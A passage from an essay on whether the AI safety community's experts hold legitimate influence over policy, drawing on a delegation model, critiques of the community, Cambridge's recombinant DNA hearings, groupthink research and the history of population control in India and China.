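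The model only partly fits AI. It helps explain who accepts a government salary when AI companies pay far more. But technical AI experts usually have their knowledge before they join the government, and that knowledge remains valuable elsewhere. They lack the skills of working within government, and a two-year appointment gives them little reason to learn them.

Bias can also be useful in itself. *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (Prendergast 2007) argues that officials who work hard because they care should be biased, and that the right direction of bias depends on whom they deal with. A patient wants heart surgery only if it is necessary, so a doctor who cares about patients will diagnose carefully. A tax cheat wants the inspector to be careless, so the government does better with inspectors who have little sympathy for taxpayers. The paper's 2004 version, which gives both examples,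 also warns that if potential recruits disagree enough, the job attracts the people the government most wants and the people it least wants, while those in between stay away.

An AI company seeking a favourable test result looks more like the taxpayer than the patient, at least when its model is dangerous. This is a reason to employ testers who worry about danger, but not to let them decide how much danger the public should accept.

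A simplified example shows how much bias a government might tolerate. Suppose the best policy on AI is a number between −1 (very light rules) and 1 (very strict rules). Every value is equally likely, and the minister does not know the right one. The loss is the square of the distance between the chosen policy and the best one, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

A minister acting blind should choose 0, the middle of the range. If *s* is the best policy, the average loss is then the average of *s*² between −1 and 1:

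½ ∫ *s*² d*s* = ⅓

An expert who knows *s* but wants rules that are stricter by a fixed amount *b* will choose *s* + *b*, for a loss of *b*². Delegating is better if this is less than ⅓, the loss from acting blind, so *b* must be less than about 0.58 in size. The minister should therefore accept even an expert whose bias is a little over a quarter of the whole range. Gailmard and Patty measure loss by distance instead of squared distance, which makes the loss from acting blind ½ and lowers the limit on bias to 0.5.

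The minister can do better by setting a ceiling on how strict the expert's policy may be. In this example the best ceiling is 1 − *b*, so with a bias of 0.5 the ceiling is also 0.5. When the best policy is below 0, the expert stays under the ceiling and overshoots by 0.5 as before. When it is above 0, the expert sets policy at the ceiling, which is the middle of the range above 0, and the average loss is only about 0.08.

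| Expert's bias | Average loss with a free hand | Average loss with the best ceiling | Average loss acting blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With a ceiling, the minister benefits from any expert whose bias is below 1. Such limits let a government use experts it would be foolish to trust completely.

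The arithmetic leaves out a good deal, including that ministers can investigate for themselves and that experts can overstep the limits set for them. Gailmard builds both possibilities into a related model in *Expertise, Subversion, and Bureaucratic Discretion*. A government with some knowledge of its own can be much choosier about its experts. In the example, a minister who found out only whether the best policy was above or below 0 would cut the loss from acting alone to 1/12, and should then refuse a free hand to any expert with a bias above about 0.29.

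The example also assumes that the expert knows the answer, but AI experts are guessing about much of it. Most importantly for legitimacy, it treats the "best policy" as a fact to be discovered. People who disagree about how to weigh a small chance of extinction against slower medical progress disagree about what counts as a loss, and expertise cannot determine whose measure the minister should use.

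### The argument against the AI safety community

Critics of the community's influence make an argument with roughly four premises:

1. Nobody elected its members.
2. Their priorities rest on values that many people reject.
3. Their money comes from very few donors.
4. The people whom AI affects have little say in what they do.

The conclusion is that they have no right to shape binding policy, however well they understand the technology.

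The first premise is true of nearly everyone who works in government. The usual reply is that ministers still decide, and sometimes they visibly do. In November 2023, as Britain hosted a summit on AI safety, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, gave a speech that applied the term to much more than the community's main concern. Wang (2024) recalls in *Contesting AI Safety* that she asked whether explicit deepfakes made by an abusive partner were not "existential" for the woman they threatened. Biden's executive order, issued two days before the speech, covered civil rights and disruption to jobs as well as biological weapons. So although RAND staff had helped to draft the order's reporting rules, elected leaders had included other priorities.

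Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, objected that Harris's speech still tied policy firmly to the idea of "safe AI". Ministers decide meaningfully only if they understand what they could refuse, and a minister with a single source of technical advice may sign everything it produces. The US centre also opened with little legislative consent, as Congress had neither authorised nor funded it.

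Some people in the community have begun to seek support from voters instead. The forum post *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?* describes its author's donation to the campaign of Alex Bores, a New York politician, and discusses how to build a powerful political bloc without giving up honesty. Winning elections would directly answer the first premise.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp give the fullest statement of the second premise in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They study global catastrophes themselves and call the work vital, but they object to the field's founding outlook, which they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines the hope that technology will carry people beyond their biological limits, the view that the best world is the one with the largest total well-being, and the belief that effects on the distant future matter most. In this outlook, an existential catastrophe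 is the loss of an enormous potential future, a broader idea than human extinction. The 2024 version of *Democratising Risk* argues that most people do not hold these values, which is awkward for a field whose researchers speak of humanity as a whole. It also says the outlook aligns with the interests of elites who are adding to the danger.

Every adviser brings values, though. A finance ministry economist who discounts the welfare of future generations has taken a moral position, and so has a regulator who puts innovation first. The dispute over a particle collider around 2000 shows that the objection also applies to experts who play down a danger. Physicists had judged the risk of the machine causing a global catastrophe to be acceptably small. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* replied that the personal standards of scientists chosen by the people who run such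 machines should not determine how much risk is acceptable, because those standards might be unrepresentative.

Many AI safety policies can also be justified without an unusual philosophy. Anyone who wants to avoid dying in an engineered epidemic has a reason to want AI models tested for their ability to help cause one. Unusual values matter more when safety requires large sacrifices. A person who gives moral weight to trillions of possible future lives might accept decades of delay in useful technology for a tiny reduction in risk, while most voters might not. Officials who favour such a trade-off owe the public an argument that does not depend on a philosophy few people share.

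Donor funding raises a legitimacy concern about political equality. A donor who pays for a dozen fellows gets staff to work on the donor's favourite problem while other people's problems wait, even though no votes are bought. The community can fairly reply that hardly anyone else was willing to fund this work and that AI companies spend heavily on lobbying, but neither point makes this concentration of influence harmless. Because the objection is to who pays the experts, public salaries would address it far better than excluding them would.

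The fourth premise concerns whose harm counts. In the 2023 editorial *AI safety on whose terms?*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argue that the prevailing technical agenda cannot deal with present or future dangers. They want a "sociotechnical" approach, which examines the institutions and people around an AI system as well as the system itself. Wang asks "safety for whom?" and cites hiring software that discriminates against women and racial minorities. Such software can do this harm while working normally, and a laboratory test for catastrophic abilities would not detect it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) counts work on bias, misinformation and privacy as safety research and calls for judging all efforts against harm from AI on their merits.

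Nelson's own career shows that experts outside the AI safety community have also pursued their values from inside government. She led the White House science office while it prepared the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which put discrimination at the centre of AI policy. That agenda also came from unelected officials with strong views. They had a better claim than the safety community to speak for people already suffering harm, but they still chose which harms to stress.

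People in AI safety can answer that the victims of a future catastrophe have no vote and no lobby, so somebody in government ought to speak for them. This is a good reason to give their interests weight, but a much weaker reason to trust any particular spokesperson, because people who do not yet exist cannot correct or dismiss whoever speaks for them. And if disaster is as near as many in the community believe, most of its victims are alive now and can speak for themselves. Many of them live abroad, which raises a problem that Scharpf described for interest rates. A German central bank decision could put French workers out of work, although no French voter had a say in it. Rules for American AI companies likewise affect people around the world who have no say in them.

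The philosopher David Estlund raises an objection that would hold even if the community were right about everything. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this knowledge gives them the right to rule. A guest who knows more about nutrition than anyone else at the table has no right to order everyone's dinner. Estlund calls the step from "you know better" to "you are in charge" the expert/boss fallacy.

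Estlund argues that political power needs a justification all reasonable people could accept, and that reasonable people will disagree about who the wise are. He adds that any group chosen for its education may share hidden biases that do more harm than its education does good. Results still matter to him, and he defends democracy partly on the grounds that it tends to make better decisions than chance would. But he thinks the public has to authorise the method of deciding.

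This objection is decisive against rule by experts but has much less force against expert advice. An institute that tests models and reports to ministers has no authority over anyone. It comes closer to having authority if it can block a product, or if ministers have no practical way to reject its advice. The more power an expert body has, the more it needs a mandate from the legislature and some way for outsiders to challenge its decisions.

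### Recombinant DNA: the scientists' rules and the city's objections

Biologists faced this problem in the 1970s, after they learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University and several colleagues feared that the technique, known as recombinant DNA, could put cancer genes or antibiotic resistance into bacteria that might escape. In 1974 they published a letter asking other scientists to voluntarily halt some experiments, and most complied. By then, the National Academy of Sciences had asked the group to draft recommendations for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research.

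In February 1975 the group held a larger meeting at Asilomar in California. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* notes that nearly all the participants were life scientists. They proposed a way to assess each experiment's risk and match safety measures to it, and NIH based official guidelines on their proposals in June 1976. In about two years, a small group of researchers had gone from warning about the risks to supplying the substance of federal rules.

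Asilomar's organisers limited the agenda to laboratory hazards, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans, although both already worried people. The narrow agenda suited the participants' expertise and helped them agree within a few days. It also meant that scientists chose the questions before the public had any real chance to suggest others.

On the evening that NIH announced its guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a hearing on the research planned at Harvard and MIT. "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake," he said. The city set up a review board and threatened to ban the research completely if the board could not agree on rules the council would accept. The board met in public twice a week that autumn. Scientists explained their experiments to people outside the field, and supporters of rival safety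 plans debated each other. Residents asked for a biohazards committee and regular inspections, and in February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that allowed the work but went beyond the federal rules.

Cambridge thus kept most of the scientists' proposals and added people who could check whether the scientists were following them. The city learned enough from the hearings that it no longer had to choose between trusting the experts completely and acting in ignorance. Issues in Science and Technology credits the process with building trust and helping Cambridge become a centre of biotechnology. The claim about biotechnology is hard to test, because Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway.

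The federal government also brought in people from outside the field. NIH's advisory committee on recombinant DNA began as a group of scientists and soon added a political scientist and an ethicist. In 1978 Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for health, enlarged the committee and added many more outsiders. In the 1980s it took up human gene therapy, part of the subject that Asilomar had set aside. The ethicist, LeRoy Walters, led the working group that wrote questions for researchers to answer, and the committee considered the researchers' proposals in public before the first approved trial in 1990.

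The public gained a share in deciding how much risk to accept while nobody knew how large the risk was. That made the decision more legitimate, even if the extra inspections turned out to be unnecessary. The feared accidents did not happen, and NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, so events did not show that the residents were better judges of danger.

An AI institute would find the Cambridge method hard to copy in full. The city could inspect a laboratory within its borders, whereas a company can release an AI model to the whole world at once. The city also took about eight months after its hearing to pass an ordinance, and AI companies now release new models more often than that. But an institute can still ask outsiders which harms it should test for, and it can do so before any particular model arrives.

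### Candour about motives

A minister cannot allow for a bias that the expert conceals. In the worked example, the best ceiling depends on knowing *b*. Suppose instead that a minister thinks an adviser equally likely to want rules that are 0.7 too strict or 0.7 too lax. The expected bias is zero, but letting the adviser decide freely would produce a loss of 0.49, which is worse than deciding without the adviser's information. Giving the same freedom to an adviser who admitted to a bias of 0.4 would produce a loss of only 0.16. Candour therefore matters to process legitimacy, and it can also give honest advisers more influence than secretive ones.

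In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong in late 2023, community members habryka and OliviaJ argued over how candid they should be. OliviaJ had moved to Washington and become more sympathetic to people who kept quiet. She had heard second-hand that a congressional office took someone less seriously after they mentioned extinction. The idea that AI might seize control takes a long time to explain, so in meetings she was tempted to mention it only briefly and talk about terrorists, foreign rivals and biological weapons instead.

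Those dangers are real, but she accepted that emphasizing them could mislead officials about what worried her most. The tone also troubled her, because she thought the standard language about balancing innovation and safety does not sound like the words of someone who believes that everyone might die.

Habryka could excuse people for explaining themselves briefly, but not for trying to hide their connections. He said people in Washington fairly often recruited fellow effective altruists, or others worried about extinction, into important policy jobs while asking them to play down how well they knew each other. They also punished people who spoke openly about these ties, according to Habryka. He argued that after the FTX fraud, the public had good reason to want to know who was connected to whom. His larger fear was that people who discovered a hidden network in government would stop trusting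 anyone who might belong to it, and would react with something like Senator McCarthy's hunt for communists in the 1950s.

Neither of them named the recruiters or said how many there were, so this is insider testimony rather than a measurement. It deserves some weight because it embarrasses their own side. But one of habryka's examples is doubtful. When a senator asked Jason Matheny how likely an AI apocalypse was and how soon it might come, Matheny answered that he did not know. Habryka took this as evasion, but Matheny may have been telling the truth.

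OliviaJ also defended privacy on practical grounds, arguing that journalists can distort what they learn and that a project that consults everyone may achieve nothing. These arguments have some merit, and officials do not owe the public a list of their friends. But she and habryka agreed that a person's social life differs from ties that people conceal because disclosure would reduce their influence. A minister would want to know about such ties. Both were glad that Politico had reported on the network, and OliviaJ thought the exposure had done very little to obstruct its work, which would mean that much of the secrecy was unnecessary.

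She decided for the time being that she would answer honestly when asked about such ties and never ask others to play them down, but would not feel obliged to raise them herself. This rule would keep an adviser from lying, but it would not help a minister who did not know there was anything to ask about. Formal disclosure rules could go further on jobs and funding, though applying them to beliefs would be difficult.

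## Groupthink and shared error

An adviser who hides nothing can still be wrong. Ministers usually guard against this by asking several experts, but that works only if the experts make different mistakes. People in a safety-motivated expert community have often read the same papers and depended on the same funders, so their agreement may reflect strong evidence or merely a common background.

### Janis's model of groupthink

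The psychologist Irving Janis introduced his theory of groupthink in 1971 and expanded it in a book the following year. Groupthink, in his account, occurs when the members of a close group want unanimity so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. He drew the idea from American policy disasters, including the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He also studied two successes for contrast, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

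Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, sets out the causes that Janis proposed. The group must be fairly cohesive, but cohesion is not enough. The danger grows if outsiders have little contact with the group, if its leader promotes a favoured answer, if it has no methodical way of reaching decisions, or if its members share a background and ideology. Stress makes matters worse, especially when the group faces a threat and sees little hope of a better plan than the leader's. Janis expected such a group to show eight symptoms:

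- an illusion of invulnerability;
- a habit of explaining warnings away;
- a belief in the group's own morality;
- stereotyped views of opponents;
- pressure on dissenters;
- self-censorship;
- an illusion of unanimity;
- self-appointed "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the others.

The group then considers few options, ignores the risks of the one it prefers and makes no contingency plans. Janis counted a decision as groupthink only if nearly all the symptoms appeared, together with the causes and this poor procedure. Many later writers apply the word to any group decision that turned out badly, which makes the theory impossible to refute.

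Few researchers have tested the model. *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed 11 laboratory studies as well as analyses of historical cases. Some experimenters made groups cohesive by putting friends together, and others by telling members that their attitudes or personalities matched. Cohesion had little or none of the effect that Janis predicted, and in three of the studies members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than other participants.

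Experiments gave more support to his claim about leaders. In a 1977 experiment, groups with directive leaders used less of the available information and suggested fewer solutions. In a 1985 experiment, groups tended to adopt a solution their leader announced early, even though members privately agreed with it less.

The least favorable result came from Won-Woo Park, who tested 23 of the groupthink model's predictions in a single experiment in 2000. According to Aldag, the data supported two of them, and Park found a significant effect in the opposite direction for seven others.

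Historical studies give Janis more support, but they are weaker tests because researchers have to rely on accounts by people who knew how the decision turned out. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared ten decisions and agreed with Janis about all seven that he had analysed in detail. They found that faults in organisation and procedure predicted groupthink, but cohesion and stress did not.

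Close friendships within an expert community therefore do not show that its members judge badly. Cohesion may give the community the influence that Mai'a Cross expects without the groupthink that Janis feared. It would be more worrying if a powerful leader or funder announced a preferred answer before the group discussed the question, or if the group had no procedure for examining alternatives.

### Being wrong together without pressure

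Experts can also share an error without being pressured to accept it. For example, NASA's scientists missed the ozone hole because they all had the same reason, based on their models, to disbelieve the data.

A standard formula shows how much such correlated error costs. Suppose *n* experts each estimate the same quantity. Their estimates are equally reliable, with variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation *r*. The variance of the average estimate is then

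σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

If the errors were independent, the average of *k* estimates would have variance σ²/*k*. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent experts who would be as reliable as the actual group:

*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation of errors | 5 experts | 20 experts | 100 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
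| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, twenty experts provide about as much information as 1.9 independent ones, and adding another eighty like them makes almost no difference. Adding one equally reliable outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs would raise the figure to 2.9, if the minister gave the outsider's estimate about a third of the weight.

Nobody can estimate *r* from experts' agreement alone, because experts who are all nearly right also agree. Estimating it requires a record of past cases in which the correct answer became known, and no such record exists for a disaster that has never happened.

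The formula measures only lost independence, not any bias that all the experts share. Suppose they overestimate a risk by 3 percentage points on average, and their individual estimates scatter independently around that inflated figure with a standard deviation of 4 points. Under the formula, twenty such experts count as twenty opinions, but their average will still be about 3 points too high, and so will the average of a thousand. Two unbiased experts with the same scatter would have an expected squared error of 8, while the biased group's would stay above 9 however many experts it included.

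Self-selection can produce such a bias even when everyone reasons honestly and independently. For example, a thousand analysts might study a danger and produce estimates that form a bell curve centred on the truth. If the most worried tenth take jobs in the field and the rest choose other work, the average estimate in the field will be about 1.75 standard deviations too high, even though nobody was pushed out. An industry that attracts the least worried tenth will have an average estimate that is too low by the same amount.

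Agreement can also be justified. Scientists agree that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone because laboratory chemistry, measurements from ground stations and flights through the ozone hole all support that conclusion. A newcomer who distrusted those scientists could repeat the measurements.

A minister needs to know why a group of experts agrees, because the remedy depends on the reason. A secret ballot would help only if members are hiding their doubts. If they have no doubts, recruiting people with other training would help, though it would add little if the consensus already rests on independent evidence.

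### The population control network

The movement to slow world population growth is a good historical test case. Its members were well informed and many meant well, yet they promoted programmes that did great harm.

Until the late 1940s, most demographers expected birth rates in poor countries to fall as people there became healthier, better educated and more urban, just as they were falling in the West. Around 1950 many of them changed their minds and began to describe population growth as a threat that governments had to tackle first. Helen Epstein recounts this change in The New York Review of Books and attributes it partly to the political panic of the time.

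*Seeing beyond the State* (Connelly, 2006) follows the network that grew up around the new view. Two of its main organisations date from 1952: the Population Council, which used Rockefeller and Ford Foundation money to pay for research and fellowships, and the International Planned Parenthood Federation (IPPF), which supported family planning associations around the world. In 1966 the Ford Foundation alone spent $26.3 million on population, about as much as the family planning budgets of India, Pakistan and six other countries combined. The organisations were formally separate, but their leaders sat on several boards at once, which according to Connelly let them steer the organisations in the same direction.

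In the 1960s, the network developed a routine for persuading governments. Local doctors and civic leaders would set up a family planning association, often with help from IPPF. The Population Council would then obtain an official invitation to send advisers, who would propose a national programme and promise foreign money for it. Once the government agreed, campaigners cited its decision as evidence of the policy's broad appeal and as a reason to approach other governments. Each new programme looked like a separate judgement that the policy was right, but the same few organisations had prompted many of them, so *n* in the formula kept growing while *k* hardly changed.

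American officials were slow to join in. In 1967 William Draper, a retired general who chaired a lobbying group and represented IPPF, got allies in Congress to make the US Agency for International Development (USAID) set aside a growing share of its budget for population control. Reimert Ravenholt ran the agency's population office from 1966 to 1979, according to The New Atlantis' *The Population Control Holocaust*, a polemic against the movement. His strategy, which he called "inundation", was to make contraceptives free and close at hand so that more people would use them, and he signed contracts for as many as 100 million monthly cycles of pills. When people stole some of the supplies and resold them, he regarded the black market as an extra distribution network. Well over half his budget went to international and private organisations. His superiors eventually tried to remove him, but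 he had so many influential supporters that the struggle took more than two years.

Ravenholt's strategy was based on the assumption that poor couples had large families mainly because they lacked contraceptives. That assumption failed badly at a later USAID clinic in Cité Soleil, a slum in Haiti's capital. The clinic opened in 1983 and sent staff from door to door, yet by the early 1990s only 10 per cent of people there regularly used contraception. The anthropologist Catherine Maternowska found that many women depended on men for money and had children with them to keep that support. An earlier Haitian project that combined family planning with pig farming and small loans had reached 40 per cent of couples.

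The population control movement included people with different aims, unlike the closed groups Janis described. Some cared most about economic growth and others about women's freedom or the environment. A few still believed in eugenics, the attempt to breed "better" people. Members also argued about methods. At a planning meeting in 1956, the demographer Frank Lorimer wanted the movement to promote sound analysis and stay out of political pressure and propaganda. Frederick Osborn, soon to be president of the Population Council, answered that "action groups" were needed too. But hardly any members disputed that births in poor countries had to fall quickly, and people who doubted it had little reason to join.

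At the United Nations, the movement did shut out its opponents. Rafael Salas, the first director of the UN's population fund, consulted only countries that favoured population control when he drew up the fund's principles. He did not submit them to the UN's Economic and Social Council, explaining that he did not want opponents such as France and the Soviet Union to restrict what he could do. In the early 1970s Philippe de Seynes, a senior UN official, warned the secretary-general that letting Draper and other private individuals play such an active part in UN policy could be compromising.

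### India: from incentives to compulsion

Prakash's *The Prehistory of Turkman Gate* shows that Indian economists and planners had been calling for fewer births since the 1930s, some because they feared that the lower castes would outnumber the upper ones. Foreign experts therefore did not impose population control on an unwilling India.

But the health minister in 1955, Rajkumari Amrit Kaur, was a follower of Gandhi and disliked artificial birth control. Douglas Ensminger, head of the Ford Foundation's office in Delhi, talked to her about population and poverty for an hour, until she asked whether he could find experts to advise her. He had already arranged for John D. Rockefeller III to pay for two American consultants out of his own pocket, so that they would not appear to represent either foundation. One of them was the demographer Frank Notestein, a central figure in the movement. Kaur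 thought she was getting a second opinion, but the consultants came from the same network as Ensminger. They helped her write her first policy statement on population, and the government set up the family planning board they recommended.

In 1966 the government adopted another of the network's proposals, financial incentives. It gave the states 11 rupees for every intrauterine device (IUD) their staff fitted, 30 for every vasectomy and 40 for every female sterilisation, to divide as they liked among patients, staff and recruiters. Famine struck Bihar that year, and hungry people went to the camps for the money. About 100,000 people there accepted sterilisation or an IUD in 1966–67, and 200,000 did the following year. Anyone who judged the programme by these numbers would have thought it was succeeding.

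Sushila Nayar, then the health minister, showed little enthusiasm for the campaign. Cabinet colleagues sidelined her, and in 1967 the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, replaced her with Sripati Chandrasekhar, a demographer who wanted to make sterilisation compulsory for every man with more than three children. The cabinet refused. Three years later a Ford Foundation report to the government raised compulsory sterilisation again and argued that the urgency of the problem "may well warrant action along these lines".

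In June 1975 Gandhi declared a state of emergency, suspended civil liberties and censored the press. According to Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations*, her son Sanjay, who held no government office, made mass sterilisation central to his own five-point programme. Officials began to require people to be sterilised if they wanted land, irrigation water, electricity, a rickshaw licence or medical care. A Swedish diplomat toured a programme that Sweden and the World Bank were supporting and heard that officials were dragging young, unmarried men to the operating table. He admitted that the stories were true "in far too many cases". Williams writes in *Storming the Citadels of Poverty* that the state sterilised millions during the Emergency and intended the drive as a technocratic cure for poverty.

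Gandhi called an election for March 1977 and lost it, along with her own seat. Her Congress party, which had governed India since independence, won no seats in Uttar Pradesh or Bihar, two large northern states where officials had pushed sterilisation hard. Voters also had reason to punish the party for mass arrests, censorship and slum clearances, so nobody can say how many votes it lost because of sterilisation alone. Later Indian campaigns mostly sterilised women instead of men.

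### China: the missile scientist's projections

China's one-child policy owed much less to the international network, though it drew on some of the same ideas. Mao Zedong's government had destroyed demography as a discipline but protected weapons scientists. One of them, Song Jian, was a Soviet-trained specialist in the control of machine systems and a protégé of Mao's trusted science adviser, according to UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010).

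In the late 1970s Song adopted the methods of the Club of Rome, a Western group that had used computer models to warn that growth would exhaust the world's resources. *Missile Science, Population Science* (Greenhalgh, 2005) argues that Song altered those methods boldly and arbitrarily, and used them to persuade China's leaders that limiting almost every couple to one child was "the only way out". Song and a colleague warned that China's population, then nearly 1 billion, was on course to reach 4.26 billion by 2080. Song's group considered 700 million or less ideal.

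The warning depended on the assumption that fertility would stop falling. China's fertility rate had fallen from almost six children per woman in 1970 to below three by the end of the decade. Susan Greenhalgh told Marketplace (2010) that China had no reliable population data at the time and that Song had treated people like missiles.

Liang Zhongtang, a self-taught demographer, opposed the policy from the start. In an interview with Marketplace (2010), he described meeting Song at a conference in Chengdu in 1979, when hardly anyone in China had a computer. With his, Song could calculate a hundred years of population figures within an hour. Liang saw that even the head of the national family planning office was absorbed by the demonstration, and guessed that the leaders would accept Song's methods. Liang warned that the policy would leave China with an ageing population and too few workers,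 and that a single child might have to support two parents and four grandparents. He also thought farmers would never comply. Critics attacked him as soon as he spoke out.

In 1984 Liang persuaded the government to try a gentler policy in Yicheng, a county in northern China. Couples there could have two children if they married late and waited between births. Liang says that by the 2000 census the county's birth rate was below the national average. One county's result isn't conclusive, but it is evidence against the claim that there was no alternative.

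Song's influence is easy to exaggerate. He gave China's leaders a scientific justification for something many of them already wanted. The Taipei Times (2026) notes that a vice-premier, Chen Muhua, had proposed the one-child policy with the support of senior leaders before Song issued his warning. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) shows that coercion also predated the policy. In the 1970s the state was already limiting urban couples to two children and rural couples to three, and local officials kept records of women's menstrual cycles to catch unauthorised pregnancies. The political scientist Tyrene White, whose work Jacka (2007) reviews in *Population Governance in the PRC*, traces the policy to the older belief that the state should plan births as it planned production.

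China's one-child policy caused enormous suffering for a doubtful gain. In 1983 alone, doctors performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations. Yet at least 70 per cent of the fall in fertility since 1970 had happened before the policy began, and for most of the 1980s the rate fluctuated rather than fell.

Chinese officials claim that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births. Whyte, Wang and Cai traced the claim to a study that extended the 1950–1970 trend in birth rates in a straight line. They compared this projection with 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 and no compulsory programme. By 1998 the average birth rate in those countries was 22 per thousand people, while the projection for China was 28. The official figure is very unlikely to be right if it rests on that projection, though some demographers still defend it.

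### Which errors came from the network

The network's first mistake was to treat high birth rates as a main cause of poverty, and to treat reducing them as an emergency. This mistake did not depend on a coercive state, and it affected how the network's members measured success. They counted operations and new users of contraception, and those counts could rise while the people concerned were starving or afraid.

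Governments were mainly responsible for compulsion. The Population Council's consultants also helped design the programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, where Whyte and colleagues say birth rates fell through economic growth and voluntary campaigns. China was already coercing people without the network's consultants. The network was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for mass coercion. Democracy does not fully explain why some countries avoided mass coercion, because South Korea and Taiwan were also under authoritarian rule at the time.

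The network still bears some blame. Epstein points out that although coercion was never a stated aim of American family planning policy, American officials and researchers often overlooked it and did far too little to stop it. President Johnson also used food aid to pressure India into pursuing its family planning targets. Osborn had said in 1956 that some countries would rely on abortion and sterilisation, and that "we must be prepared to accept very different approaches from our own". Bernard Berelson, a later president of the Population Council, doubted that coercion was ethical or would work, but still called for research into "a mass involuntary method". After 1983, when forced sterilisation and abortion were official policy in China, IPPF and the UN's population fund kept supporting the country's family planning association, some of whose leaders also worked for the government.

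The dissenters had foreseen much of what went wrong. Lorimer had worried about propaganda, de Seynes about private influence, and Liang about farmers and old age. The demographers of the 1940s had expected development to bring birth rates down, and by the 1990s rates had fallen about as fast in countries with small programmes as in those with aggressive ones. But not all dissent was well founded. Kaur's objection came from Gandhi's belief that sex without reproduction was a sin, which was a poor guide to what women in Delhi or Bihar wanted.

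Defenders of the movement credit it with spreading voluntary family planning, which Epstein calls one of the great successes of public health. Contraception lets women space their pregnancies, which improves their children's health and reduces fatal complications and abortions. It can also make women more independent. Epstein adds that most programmes were not coercive and that Connelly says too little about these benefits. Connelly himself argued in a Wilson Center talk, *The Crazy Aunt in the Basement*, that past distortions do not discredit the whole movement.

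The defence is sound for clinics that women are free to ignore, but the harm came from targets that officials had to meet. The movement accepted this in 1994, when activists and health experts at a UN conference in Cairo committed to ending programmes with numerical goals. Indian voters had voted out Gandhi's government 17 years earlier.

### The wrong pandemic

Advisers who belong to no movement also make correlated errors. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024), on Britain's preparedness for a pandemic, found that the government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, was written for influenza and had never been properly tested. When a coronavirus arrived, ministers neither applied the strategy nor adapted it. Britain also had no test, trace and isolate system that it could expand quickly. The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable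 deaths* reported that the government, civil servants and scientists had prepared for the "wrong pandemic".

Hallett concluded that groupthink often undermined the experts' advice. Ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did too little to challenge it, while advisers lacked the freedom to dissent. Civil Service World's *Covid inquiry groupthink and churn fuelled UK governments poor pandemic response* reports that the former prime minister David Cameron and two of his ministers cited groupthink as part of the problem, but that other witnesses did not.

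Hallett's finding combines several faults. Advisers who feel unable to speak up fit Janis's model. A narrow range of advice may reflect whom the government chose to ask. A shared assumption that the next pandemic would be influenza is correlated error. That assumption had some basis, since influenza had caused four pandemics since 1918, but the planners were wrong to prepare for nothing else, even after the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS had killed people in other countries. A national AI institute could make the same mistake by testing only for the disasters its staff already fear.

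"Groupthink" can also be a convenient excuse, because it spreads the blame across the whole group. The psychologists Stephen Reicher and John Drury argued in The Guardian that blaming groupthink for Britain's Covid mistakes hid the real reasons for bad decisions. Dominic Cummings, who had been the prime minister's chief adviser, used the word 15 times in his evidence to Parliament.

### Signs of a closed group

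Ministers cannot see what experts privately think, but they can see how the experts work. These cases suggest five things to check:

| What to check | Closed group | Well-founded consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Who confirms the findings | Bodies that share members, funders or data | People with different methods, funders and interests |
| How members treat dissent | They bypass or replace the dissenter | They test the dissenter's claim and publish the result |
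| Whether critics can check the work | Only insiders have the data or equipment | Critics can repeat the analysis |
| What would change members' minds | They cannot say | They name it in advance, and have changed course before |
| How members measure success | By their own activity | By the harm that they prevent |

The ozone scientists pass most of these tests. Robert Watson sent Donald Heath's claim to an international panel, and company scientists accepted the same chemistry as everyone else. But NASA missed the ozone hole, so people in a group with good habits can still all overlook the same thing.

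Some of the signs are easy to fake. Ensminger made two consultants look independent by changing who paid them, so a minister should ask who recommended an expert as well as who employs them. The existence of dissenters also proves little, because an industry can pay for them, as tobacco companies did for decades.

Checking each claim separately also helps, because experts may be right about a danger and wrong about the remedy. In the 1940s demographers correctly predicted that the world's population would triple in sixty years. The later claim that only a crash programme could slow population growth had much weaker support, but ministers heard it from people who had been right about the growth.

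## How sound the AI safety community's judgement has been

In experiments on Janis's theory of groupthink, closeness alone did not make groups judge badly, so the fact that many people in AI safety live, work and socialise together is weak evidence of poor judgement. Studies of how the community's ideas spread and forecasts whose outcomes are now known are better evidence.

### How the community's ideas spread

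Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, set out to explain how the community forms and sustains itself. Their study, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, appeared in the journal First Monday in 2024. Its method is descriptive. The researchers picked four of the community's activities and argued that together they spread its moral convictions and its factual claims:

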